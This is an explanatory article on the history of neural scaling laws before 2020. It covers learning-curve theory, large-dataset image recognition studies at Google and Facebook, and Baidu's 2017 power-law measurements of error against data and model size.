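# Precursors of neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2019

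## What was known about data, model size and error before 2017

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data or the computation used to train it grows. They became famous in 2020, when OpenAI published them for language models. Researchers had already gathered and published much of the evidence for them between 2017 and 2019, building on some thirty years of earlier work on how machine learning systems improve with more examples.

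### Networks, loss and learning curves

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives (the pixels of a photograph, say) by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and their count is its size. They usually start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, often millions of times. For language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy, a measure of average surprise that is low when the network gives a high probability to the word or character that actually comes next.

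Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Hutter (2021) explains in *Learning Curve Theory* that it is proportional to the product of the number of updates, the number of examples per update and the number of parameters. Doubling both the network's size and the amount of data, with each example used once, therefore quadruples the compute.

A network can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so what matters is its generalization error, the error on examples it was not trained on. A learning curve plots generalization error against the amount of training data. Each point requires a complete training run from scratch, for example one on 1,000 examples and another on 2,000. A training curve comes from a single run and plots error against the number of updates so far. Viering and Loog (2021) complain in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that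 many researchers use "learning curve" for both. The confusion is harmful because a flat training curve shows that more training on the same dataset no longer improves the network, but not how ten times the data would affect the error.

### Power laws, and what bends them

Many measured learning curves come close to a power law:

error = a × (data)^b, with b negative.

The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. With b = −0.5, each halving of the error takes four times as much data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(a) + b × log(data), which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. The curve therefore becomes straight on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000), and a straight line is easy to extend with a ruler.

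| Training examples | Error, exponent −0.5 | The same, plus an irreducible 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 16,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 64,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 256,000 | 1.25% | 5.25% |

The last column adds an irreducible error of 4%, which remains however much data the network gets. Quadrupling the data still halves the error above 4%, but the total shrinks by a smaller proportion each time, so the line flattens on logarithmic axes. The slope is −0.39 between the first two points and −0.15 between the last two, though the underlying exponent is −0.5 throughout.

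Such a floor can arise because the task is noisy, so that no model could do better, or because the model is too small to represent the right answer, in which case a larger model lowers the floor. The curve bends the same way in both cases, which is one reason people could look at identical curves and disagree about whether a method was near its limit.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much data is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes twice as much data with an exponent of −1, four times as much with −0.5 and about a thousand times as much with −0.1.

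### The exponents that theory predicted

Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, showed that a learner's inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others, can be quantified and is directly related to how well it learns. A journal article, *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, followed in 1988. Work in this tradition produced guarantees about error. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues set out the simplest of these, which takes only a few lines, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*.

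Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that fits all m training examples. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases fits one random example with probability 1 − ε, and all m with probability (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any rule with an error of at least ε fits all m examples is then at most N × (1 − ε)^m. Setting this bound to a small δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ln(N/δ)/m. With a million candidate rules and 99% confidence, the error is at most about 1.8% after 1,000 examples and about 0.9% after 2,000. Doubling the data halves the bound, so the exponent on m is −1.

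The other classical exponent, −0.5, comes from noise. An estimate of a coin's bias is accurate to about five percentage points after 100 flips and two and a half after 400. This square-root law applies to the guarantee when none of the candidate rules is exactly right. For infinite families of rules, theorists replaced the number of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and both exponents stayed the same.

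These are worst-case bounds, and a real curve can fall much faster. Physicists and mathematicians therefore used tools from statistical mechanics to calculate average behaviour. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found that the form of the curve depended on the assumptions. For a deterministic machine and noiseless examples, error falls as a power of the number of examples, with exponent −1 if exactly one setting of the parameters is correct and −2 if a whole region of settings is. With noisy examples, the exponent for a deterministic machine is −0.5. For a machine whose answers are partly random, noisy examples give a constant plus a term with exponent −1. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, showed that networks with continuously varying weights follow a power law once there are enough examples,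 while other kinds can jump from poor to perfect generalization.

In much of this theory, adding parameters raised the predicted error. Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) that for noiseless two-way classification the error, measured as an entropy, approaches the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, whatever the architecture. By that formula, a network with twice as many parameters needs twice as many examples to reach the same error. Yet Haussler and Kearns's group noted that experiments with handwritten digits had already produced good generalization from considerably fewer examples than the network had weights. The VC bounds give no guarantee with so few examples.

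*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) points out that the bounds require either that the model family contain a correct model or that there be far more examples than the model could memorize. Real applications often meet neither condition. Hutter adds that practically any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and more data than parameters, ends up with an exponent of −0.5 or −1, so a shallower measured slope must have another cause. Before 2017, then, experimenters had good reason to expect a power law but could not reliably calculate its exponent.

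### Measurements from digits to speech

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves* (1993), avoided this problem by measuring the exponent. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where training a network on the full set of 60,000 handwritten digits took weeks, and they wanted to know in advance which designs were worth training on all of it. The design that did best on a small sample might not do best on the full set, because learning curves can cross.

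They modelled test error as a floor plus a shrinking power-law term, and training error as the same floor minus the same term. The sum of the two errors is twice the floor, and their difference is a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few training runs that use little compute are therefore enough to find the floor and the power law's coefficient and exponent.

The group's main test was on a modified version of LeNet, an early digit-reading network. After training on up to 12,000 digits, the new network was clearly better than the old one, but the group had to decide whether the improvement justified three weeks of full training. Extrapolating from three points, they predicted that at 60,000 digits its error would be less than half that of the original. They ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. Researchers later used scaling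 laws in the same way, doing small runs to decide whether a large one was worthwhile. The group also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no existing theory explained.

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide where to put their effort. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they studied the choice between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". This task needed no hand labeling, since any well-edited text already contains the right answer. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on growing portions of it. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data, and it was still rising at a billion words.

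Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how easily a researcher could have missed this. When Banko and Brill plotted accuracy on ordinary axes for up to one million words, it seemed to level off. When they used a logarithmic axis and extended the data to one billion words, the plateau disappeared. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. A trivial program that looked up the neighbouring words in a table of counts was among the best at one million words and the worst at one billion. Most papers in the field compared methods at one million words or fewer, so many of their conclusions were open to doubt. Banko and Brill suggested spending more on data and less on comparing algorithms.

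However, it took a thousand times more text, a billion words instead of a million, to raise accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2% to 98.8%, and on "among" and "between" from 81.8% to 90.2%. If error followed a power law in the amount of text, these figures would imply exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09. Two points cannot establish a power law, but both exponents are far from −0.5. The extra text also needed correct labels. When the researchers let their programs label it, accuracy improved a little and then declined. They attributed 42% of the errors that one method still made after a billion words to contexts that were ambiguous given what the method could take into account, which more data would not resolve. Another 57% occurred because the nearby word that indicated the right answer had never appeared in training.

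In their widely read essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, because so much of language consists of events that are individually rare but collectively common. Their main example was a Google collection of word-sequence counts from a trillion words of web text. It was full of errors and had no expert annotation, but it was a million times larger than the standard corpus when they were students. They also cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on but quite well with millions.

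The essay contains no fitted curve, and it describes a "threshold of sufficient data" rather than steady improvement along a power law. Still, its point about rare events may help to explain shallow exponents. Hutter later analysed a toy model in which a learner memorizes the label of every word it meets and fails only on new ones. If word frequencies follow a power law, as they roughly do in real text, the learner's error does too, and a long enough tail of rare words can make the exponent arbitrarily shallow.

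None of this work involved the deep networks that came to dominate the field after 2012. The clearest early learning curve for those networks came from *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a speech recognizer from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to turn audio directly into text. Baidu's researchers trained one design, with 68 million parameters, on random fractions of almost 12,000 hours of transcribed English speech. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system got wrong.

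| Hours of training speech | Word error, ordinary speech | Word error, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

The developers described this as a power law in which each tenfold increase in data removes about 40% of the errors, which corresponds to an exponent near −0.22. However, the first tenfold increase removed 53% of the errors on ordinary speech and the second removed 39%, and the slope between neighbouring points flattens steadily from −0.33 to −0.17. A floor on the error would produce this flattening, and the network may have been too small for the larger datasets, since its size stayed the same throughout. Consistent with this explanation, a separate experiment on the full data found that enlarging one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters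 cut the error on ordinary speech from 10.59% to 7.78%. The developers also suspected that variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this.

### What was missing in early 2017

Each of these studies covered a single application, and they reported curves of different shapes. Banko and Brill found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the data, a trend that cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Baidu's engineers found a power law but did not test other formulas. Results outside neural networks were mixed. Viering and Loog describe one study of decision trees in which a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets, and another, on 121 datasets, in which an exponential curve fitted best far more often.

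There was even less evidence about model size. Hestness and colleagues reviewed the literature and could extract little more than an estimate, based on Banko and Brill's figures, that the size of two of their models grew as the amount of data to the power 0.72. Nobody had yet varied data and model size together over a wide range, using modern networks on several unrelated tasks, to check whether one relation held for all of them. A laboratory that wanted to halve its error on a new task therefore could not tell whether it needed four times as much data or a thousand times as much. Baidu researchers published such a test in December 2017.

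## Image recognition with hundreds of millions of pictures, 2017 to 2019

Five months before Baidu's test appeared, a group at Google trained an image-recognition network on 300 million pictures. Most research in the field then relied on ImageNet, whose standard training set contains 1.28 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers trained a network on these photographs and reported its accuracy on another 50,000. For harder tasks, such as drawing a box around every object in a scene, they had fewer labelled pictures, so they usually pretrained a network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the smaller dataset.

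Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pointed out that networks and the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train them had become more powerful over the previous five years, while the largest training set in common use had stayed the same size. They blamed the lack of larger hand-checked collections. Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, had trained networks on 100 million Flickr photographs, using captions instead of manual labels. The networks learned useful features, but object-detection scores levelled off. Sun's group suspected that the networks had been too small to benefit, and that Flickr's pictures were less varied and more noisily labelled than a sample of the whole web.

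The cost of labels was only part of the reason. The full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million pictures was public, but Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) observed in *Big Transfer (BiT)* that researchers had mostly overlooked it. This may be because, in their experiments, training on the larger collection with the usual recipe gave worse results than training on the smaller one.

### Google's JFT-300M

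JFT-300M was an internal Google dataset of 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels using web text, links between pages and user behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise". The categories also varied greatly in size, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

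Sun's group trained ResNet-101, a standard network with 101 layers, on this dataset. They planned ten passes through the images but ran out of time after four, which took two months on 50 GPUs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network classified 79.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. On COCO, a standard test of object detection, its average precision rose from 34.3 to 37.4 when they pretrained it on both ImageNet and JFT-300M. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately a system names objects and places boxes around them. About 11% of the ImageNet test images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing them barely changed the results.

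To measure the effect of dataset size, the researchers pretrained the network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images as well as on the full set. Detection scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. The researchers concluded that performance grows logarithmically with data, as Banko and Brill had found for text. In a control experiment with 30 million images, labels from 18,000 categories gave a score of 31.9 and labels from about 1,000 categories gave 31.2, which suggested that the images themselves mattered more than the variety of labels.

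This curve combines the effects of data and training time, because every subset got four passes, so a network that saw a tenth of the images also trained for a tenth as long. Training time had a large effect at this scale. Pretraining on ImageNet's one million images gave a detection score of 27.4 after 12 passes and 34.5 after 150, compared with 31.9 after four passes over 30 million JFT images. Part of the rise that Sun and colleagues attributed to data must therefore have come from additional training compute. But they thought their results understated the value of data, because they had based their training settings on experience with one million images.

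The gain from using a larger dataset also depended on model size. Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M added 1.87 points to the detection score of a 50-layer network and 3 points to that of a 152-layer network.

### Facebook's hashtags

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, used ten times as many images. They trained networks at Facebook on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images to predict the hashtags users had attached to them. Nobody labelled or cleaned the images by hand. A program only merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos.

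The networks had between 43 million and 829 million parameters. When the researchers trained them on ImageNet alone, accuracy stopped rising at about 79.6% with a network of 193 million parameters, because the dataset was too small for larger networks to help. After pretraining on 940 million Instagram images, the same network reached 84.2%, one with 466 million parameters reached 85.1%, and the largest reached 85.4%, the best result anyone had reported for a single view of each image.

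The group plotted a learning curve by varying the number of Instagram images from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion. Like Sun and colleagues, they found that multiplying the data by a fixed factor raised accuracy by a roughly fixed number of points, and that larger networks gained more from each step. The gains shrank where accuracy was already too high to keep rising at the same rate. They also shrank between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images on tests where accuracy was still far from its maximum. The researchers suspected that their networks were too small for so many images.

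Their most practical finding was that the best choice of hashtags depended on the test. One set of about 1,500 hashtags matched ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while another set of 17,000 covered nouns in general. On the standard ImageNet test, 940 million images with the matching hashtags did as well as 3.5 billion with the general ones, so choosing suitable labels could help as much as having nearly four times the data. On a harder version of the test with 9,000 categories, the general set scored about 7 points higher. Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. Replacing a quarter of the hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

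### How small models and short training hid the benefit

Kolesnikov's group at Google varied the size of the dataset, the size of the network and the length of training. Their results explain much of the earlier disappointment with large datasets. The table compares the results of pretraining the same network on three datasets. The ImageNet column is for their largest network, which has 928 million parameters, and the detection column is for a smaller one.

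| Pretraining images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (standard ImageNet) | 81.3% | 41.7 |
| 14.2 million (full ImageNet) | 85.4% | 43.2 |
| 300 million (JFT-300M) | 87.5% | 43.8 |

The smallest network, however, sometimes did worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet, so a researcher who tried only this network could easily have concluded that more data was useless.

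Short training was just as misleading, because it hid the benefit of the larger dataset. The usual ImageNet schedule is 90 passes over 1.28 million images, or roughly 100 million image presentations. The same number of presentations allows only about eight passes over 14.2 million images, and a network pretrained that way did worse on ImageNet than one pretrained on the small dataset. When training lasted three or ten times as long, the larger dataset gave clearly better results.

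Training on JFT-300M could appear to have stalled when the network was still improving. The error hardly seemed to change over eight GPU-weeks, but it clearly fell over eight GPU-months. Engineers who see a plateau often finish the run by reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When Kolesnikov and colleagues did this too early, the final network was significantly worse.

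Kolesnikov and colleagues made 40 passes over JFT-300M, ten times as many as Sun and colleagues. The ImageNet accuracy of models trained on the same 300 million images rose from 79.2% in 2017 to 87.5% in 2019, with a larger network, longer training and several technical changes. That gain is much bigger than the one Sun and colleagues got by replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M.

### Logarithmic gains and power laws compared

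Both Google's group in 2017 and Facebook's in 2018 called the trend logarithmic, whereas Baidu's researchers fitted power laws to ImageNet error in December 2017. A logarithmic rule has the form:

accuracy = A + B × log(data).

A logarithmic rule adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy with every tenfold increase in data, while a power law removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Suppose a network has an error rate of 30% after training on 10 million images and 25% after training on 100 million. A logarithmic rule through these two points predicts that the error falls by five percentage points with each tenfold increase. A power law through the same points predicts that it falls by a sixth each time, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.079.

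| Training images | Error, logarithmic rule | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30% | 30% |
| 30 million | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| 100 million | 25% | 25% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 20.8% |
| 10 billion | 15% | 17.4% |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 12.1% |
| 100 trillion | −5% | 8.4% |

Between 10 and 100 million images, the two curves differ by at most about 0.11 points. An error rate near 27%, measured on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so an experiment of that size could not distinguish them. If the curves instead agreed at 10 million and one billion images, the largest gap between them would be about half a point. Training choices can easily change accuracy by more than that. Before adding any data, Sun's group trained ResNet-101 to an ImageNet accuracy a full point higher than its original developers had.

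A power law and a logarithmic rule give similar results when the exponent is close to zero. If the data grows by a factor r, a power law with exponent b multiplies the error by r^b, or e^(b × ln r). When b × ln r is close to zero, this is approximately 1 + b × ln r, which is a logarithmic rule. With an exponent of −0.079 and ten times the data, the exact factor is 0.83 and the approximation gives 0.82. With the classical exponent of −0.5, the exact factor would be 0.32 and the approximation would be negative. Progress in vision was slow, so the two rules were hard to distinguish there.

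The predictions of the logarithmic rule and the power law diverge with more data because the logarithmic rule eventually predicts a negative error, in this example beyond 10 trillion images. Before that point, the logarithmic rule is more optimistic, even though the word "logarithmic" suggests diminishing returns. It predicts that the error will fall from 10% to 5% with ten times the data, whereas the power law requires more than 6,000 times the data for any halving.

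Irreducible error further complicates the comparison. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' table, ImageNet accuracy rises by 3.9 points over the first tenfold increase in data and by 1.6 points per tenfold increase over the second step. These gains would be equal under a logarithmic rule, and a pure power law does not fit either, since the exponent changes from −0.10 to −0.05. A floor on the error could explain the flattening, as with Baidu's speech recognizer. ImageNet does have a floor, because many of its labels are ambiguous or wrong. When people reviewed the best network's mistakes, they clearly preferred the official label in only 19% of cases. However, the flattening is not conclusive evidence of a floor, since the three datasets also differ in content and label quality.

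### Objections and replies

Outsiders could not check most of this work. Google did not release JFT-300M, and Mahajan and colleagues admitted that nobody else could download their Instagram images in bulk or replicate their results. However, Facebook published its trained networks, so others could test them, and Kolesnikov's group showed a four-point gain from the full ImageNet, which anyone could use.

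Cost was another obstacle. Training a network of 194 million parameters, which was not the largest, on 3.5 billion images took about 22 days on 336 GPUs. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) noted in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that nobody could search thoroughly for good training settings at that cost, so they regarded the published gains as a lower bound. Most of the team worked for Scale AI, which sells data labelling.

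The most damaging criticism in 2018 came from three Facebook researchers, two of whom had also worked on the hashtag study. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) pointed out that about 3,000 times more pretraining data had improved object detection by only about 1.5 points, or less than half a point per tenfold increase. They also showed that a detector trained on COCO from random parameters could match one pretrained on ImageNet if it trained for longer. This held even with 10,000 COCO images, but not with 1,000, where the pretrained detector scored 9.9 and the other 3.5. They advised collecting more data for the task itself.

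The hashtag study already contained part of an answer. Its networks improved much more on a version of the detection test that tolerates imprecise boxes, and they got worse at locating joints on the human body. Networks trained to predict hashtags apparently learned what was in a picture but not exactly where it was. The criticism therefore concerns how well one task prepares a network for another, and doesn't show that more data stops helping on the task a network trains for, which is what an ordinary learning curve measures. On classification, Kolesnikov and colleagues found large benefits even where labelled data was scarce. Their best network reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning on ten images per category, about the same as a standard 50-layer network trained on all 1.28 million images.

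A different worry was that accuracy on familiar tests was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy on it fell by 11% to 14%, although the networks that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. ObjectNet, a 2019 test that shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, was much harder. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), leading networks lost about 40% to 45% of their performance on it. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, traced part of the drop to scenes with several objects but still found a severe drop after correcting for this.

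More data reduced this problem but did not solve it. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) tested Facebook's published networks on images degraded by noise, blur or simulated bad weather. Instagram pretraining lowered one design's error score from 66.6 to 51.7, and the largest network reached 45.7. However, an attacker who deliberately altered the pixels could reduce accuracy to nearly zero. The networks also still relied on texture. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best network classified it by shape 43% of the time, compared with 96% for people. On ObjectNet, Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network included the right answer in its top five guesses 80% of the time, almost 25 points better than the previous record. This result required both the larger model and the larger dataset.

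*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 networks to see whether any did better on unfamiliar images than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several kinds of natural change, but it added only one or two points. Sun's JFT-300M network showed no such gain. Taori's group concluded that the problem would probably require new algorithms. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues were more optimistic, reporting in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that increasing both data and model size improved robustness significantly.

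Private data made this dispute harder to settle. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), pretraining on Instagram images cut the error on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains plenty of art, and the researchers had no access to the training images, so they could not tell whether the network could handle a new kind of image or had seen many similar ones in training.

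### The shape of the curve in later studies

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured the curve over a much wider range. They trained transformers, the network design behind modern language models, with five million to two billion parameters on up to three billion images. They then plotted the lowest ImageNet error for each amount of training compute, C. Over more than two orders of magnitude the result was a power law, but it flattened at both ends, and they described the whole curve with:

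error = a × (C + d)^−b + c.

The constant c is the irreducible error. The constant d flattens the curve where there is little training, because even a barely trained network can get some answers right by guessing a common category. Only the large networks improved when the data grew from one to three billion images. The largest reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, its first guess was correct for 70.5% of images, compared with 58.7% for the best network from *Big Transfer*.

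Extrapolation from small experiments remained unreliable. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Lucas, Acuna and colleagues fitted four formulas, including a logarithm and a power law with a constant, to ImageNet accuracy. When they used half of the training images, every formula predicted accuracy on larger subsets to within 6 points. With a tenth of the images, the predictions diverged widely, and the logarithm and the power law did worse than an arctangent curve, which levels off. Even small errors in predicted accuracy led to large errors in the estimated number of images needed. Reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 images, and the estimates from formulas fitted to half the data were off by between 120,000 and 310,000. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) reports better average predictions from a power law whose exponent can change partway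 along the curve.

The power law with a floor has since fit results outside image classification. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained 72 models that generate driving video, with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Loss fell towards a constant as a power of model size, with an exponent of −0.21, and was still falling at the largest size.

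## Baidu's power-law measurements, December 2017

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They used larger networks as the amount of data increased, and fitted power laws to the results. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

The researchers wanted a better basis for planning. Deep learning had advanced through better network designs, more data and more computation, but they complained that better designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany". A company can choose to buy more data and computers, and if it could also predict how far the error would fall, it could judge in advance whether the purchase was worthwhile.

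### How they measured a curve

For each task, the researchers chose a recent network design with near state-of-the-art results and reproduced those results. They shuffled the training set so that any part would resemble the whole, then cut it into subsets called shards. Each shard was about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%), and their sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They measured every network's error on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

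Next the researchers removed regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training examples, for instance by penalizing large parameters. Regularization limits how much a network can store, and they wanted to find out how many parameters each shard needed. In translation they kept one form of it, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they got similar exponents without it.

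They then trained networks with various numbers of layers and units on the smallest shard and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For the next shard, they guessed how much larger the best network would be, trained randomly selected candidates around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also tried different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update). Finally, they fitted error = a × (data)^b to the results of the networks they had kept.

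The translation experiment shows why they chose a new network for each shard. When they trained a network of 17 million parameters on each shard of a German–English dataset, its error followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of −0.36. A network of 48 million parameters gave −0.30. The error of the best network for each shard followed a power law over a longer range, with no constant and an exponent of only −0.128. A company planning a larger system needs this shallower exponent because it describes how error falls when the network can grow, while the steeper ones describe how quickly a network of fixed size approaches its minimum error.

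### The measured exponents

The table gives the exponents for error and for the size of the best network. The model-size figures for translation and speech come from *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). The last column is calculated from the error exponent and ignores any irreducible error.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent for error | Exponent for model size | Data needed to halve the error |
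|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 0.68 | 225 times |
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 0.69 | 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 1,600 times |
| ImageNet | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 0.57 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 0.54 | 10 times |

All of these exponents are shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that classical theory predicts. The researchers suspected that the exponent depended on the structure of each task, but they could not derive it and had to measure it every time.

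The choice of error measure also affects the exponent. On ImageNet, the same set of experiments gave −0.309 for the error rate of the network's first guess, −0.350 for cross-entropy and −0.488 for the rate at which the correct answer was missing from its top five guesses. Comparing an exponent for cross-entropy with one for an error rate is therefore risky. But the measure alone cannot explain the gap between images and words, since the ImageNet exponent is still about five times as large when cross-entropy is used for both.

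The best model size grew more slowly than the data, with an exponent of 0.69, so doubling the text requires about 1.6 times as many parameters. The 2019 paper gives an intuitive reason to expect an exponent below 1: if the number of parameters had to grow as fast as the dataset, one might as well store the dataset.

In speech recognition, Baidu trained networks of fixed size on increasing amounts of audio. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. A version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the power-law line for longer. This supports the suspicion that a fixed network size caused some of the flattening in Baidu's 2015 speech curve.

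### Three regions

Hestness's group divided a typical learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per category were wrong nearly 99.9% of the time, as expected from random guesses among 1,000 categories. With more data, the curve enters the power-law region, and eventually it should flatten at the irreducible error.

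The researchers measured the first two regions but observed the third only on toy problems. They suggested using human performance to estimate roughly where the third might begin, since a network can probably still improve if people do better with the same information.

A good new design may look useless when tested on a small dataset, because with too few examples its results fall in the flat first region. Networks with poorly chosen starting values or training settings sometimes did no better than guessing even with enough data for the power-law region. The researchers had no general method for deciding how much data a trial needed.

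### From data to compute

The error halves when the data grows by a factor r such that r^b = 1/2, so r = 2^(1/|b|). This factor is 2^(1/0.309), or about 9.4, for ImageNet and 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000, for word prediction. Baidu measured an exponent of −0.070 for another network design, which lowers the word prediction factor to about 20,000, so a small difference in slope matters greatly over such a long extrapolation.

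Halving the loss of a word model may not be possible. The 2019 paper gives the best loss at the time as 3.37 nats per word (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Half of that is about 1.7 nats, which is below the paper's target of 2.48 nats. That target is close to a lower bound based on Claude Shannon's 1951 work, and the loss has a lower bound because English text is partly unpredictable.

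A small reduction in this loss makes the model considerably less uncertain. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.066, or 0.86, which lowers it from 3.37 to about 2.90 nats. At 3.37 nats, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 29 equally likely words, because e^3.37 is about 29. At 2.90 nats, the equivalent number of words is about 18.

The 2017 paper contains no formula for error as a function of training compute, but its exponents imply one. The compute for one pass through the data is roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. The 2019 paper confirmed the second half of this for all five tasks: the arithmetic per example grew linearly with the number of parameters once a network had more than 30 to 100 million of them. If the best model size grows as (data)^s, then:

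compute ∝ data × (data)^s = (data)^(1 + s)

error ∝ (compute)^(b / (1 + s)).

For word prediction, the exponent for compute is −0.066/1.69, or about −0.039. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 9%, and halving the loss would take about 50 million times the compute. For ImageNet, the exponent is −0.309/1.57, or about −0.20. Ten times the compute cuts the error by more than a third, and 34 times the compute halves it.

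These estimates assume that the number of passes through the data stays the same as the dataset grows. They may also be pessimistic, because Baidu selected the network with the lowest error for a given amount of data, regardless of compute. With a fixed compute budget, a different balance between model size and data might give a lower error.

### Whether better networks change the slope

The paper's most surprising claim was that better designs and training methods lowered the curve without making it steeper. For word prediction, the researchers compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with recurrent highway networks. Both are recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry information forward from earlier words. Their exponents were −0.066 and −0.070. Increasing the depth of the LSTMs from two layers to four made them about 1.5% worse but did not change the slope.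 In speech recognition, two quite different designs had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

They also trained the character models with two rules for updating parameters. A newer rule called Adam gave an exponent of −0.095, and plain stochastic gradient descent gave −0.094. Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout, although its best networks needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

Network design still matters, especially on tasks where adding data helps least. When the slope is shallow, it takes much more data to match the gain from a better design. At a slope of −0.094, a 5% reduction in loss is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much text. In word prediction, a design that lowered the loss by 14% would be equivalent to having ten times as much text, while on ImageNet a 5% reduction in error is equivalent to having only about 1.2 times as many images.

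If a model's design never changed the slope of its learning curve, researchers could compare designs on small datasets and trust that the best one would also be best on large datasets. Cortes and colleagues could not rely on this in 1993, because learning curves can cross. Hestness's group proposed searching for a good design on a small dataset and then scaling it up, provided the small dataset was already in the power-law region.

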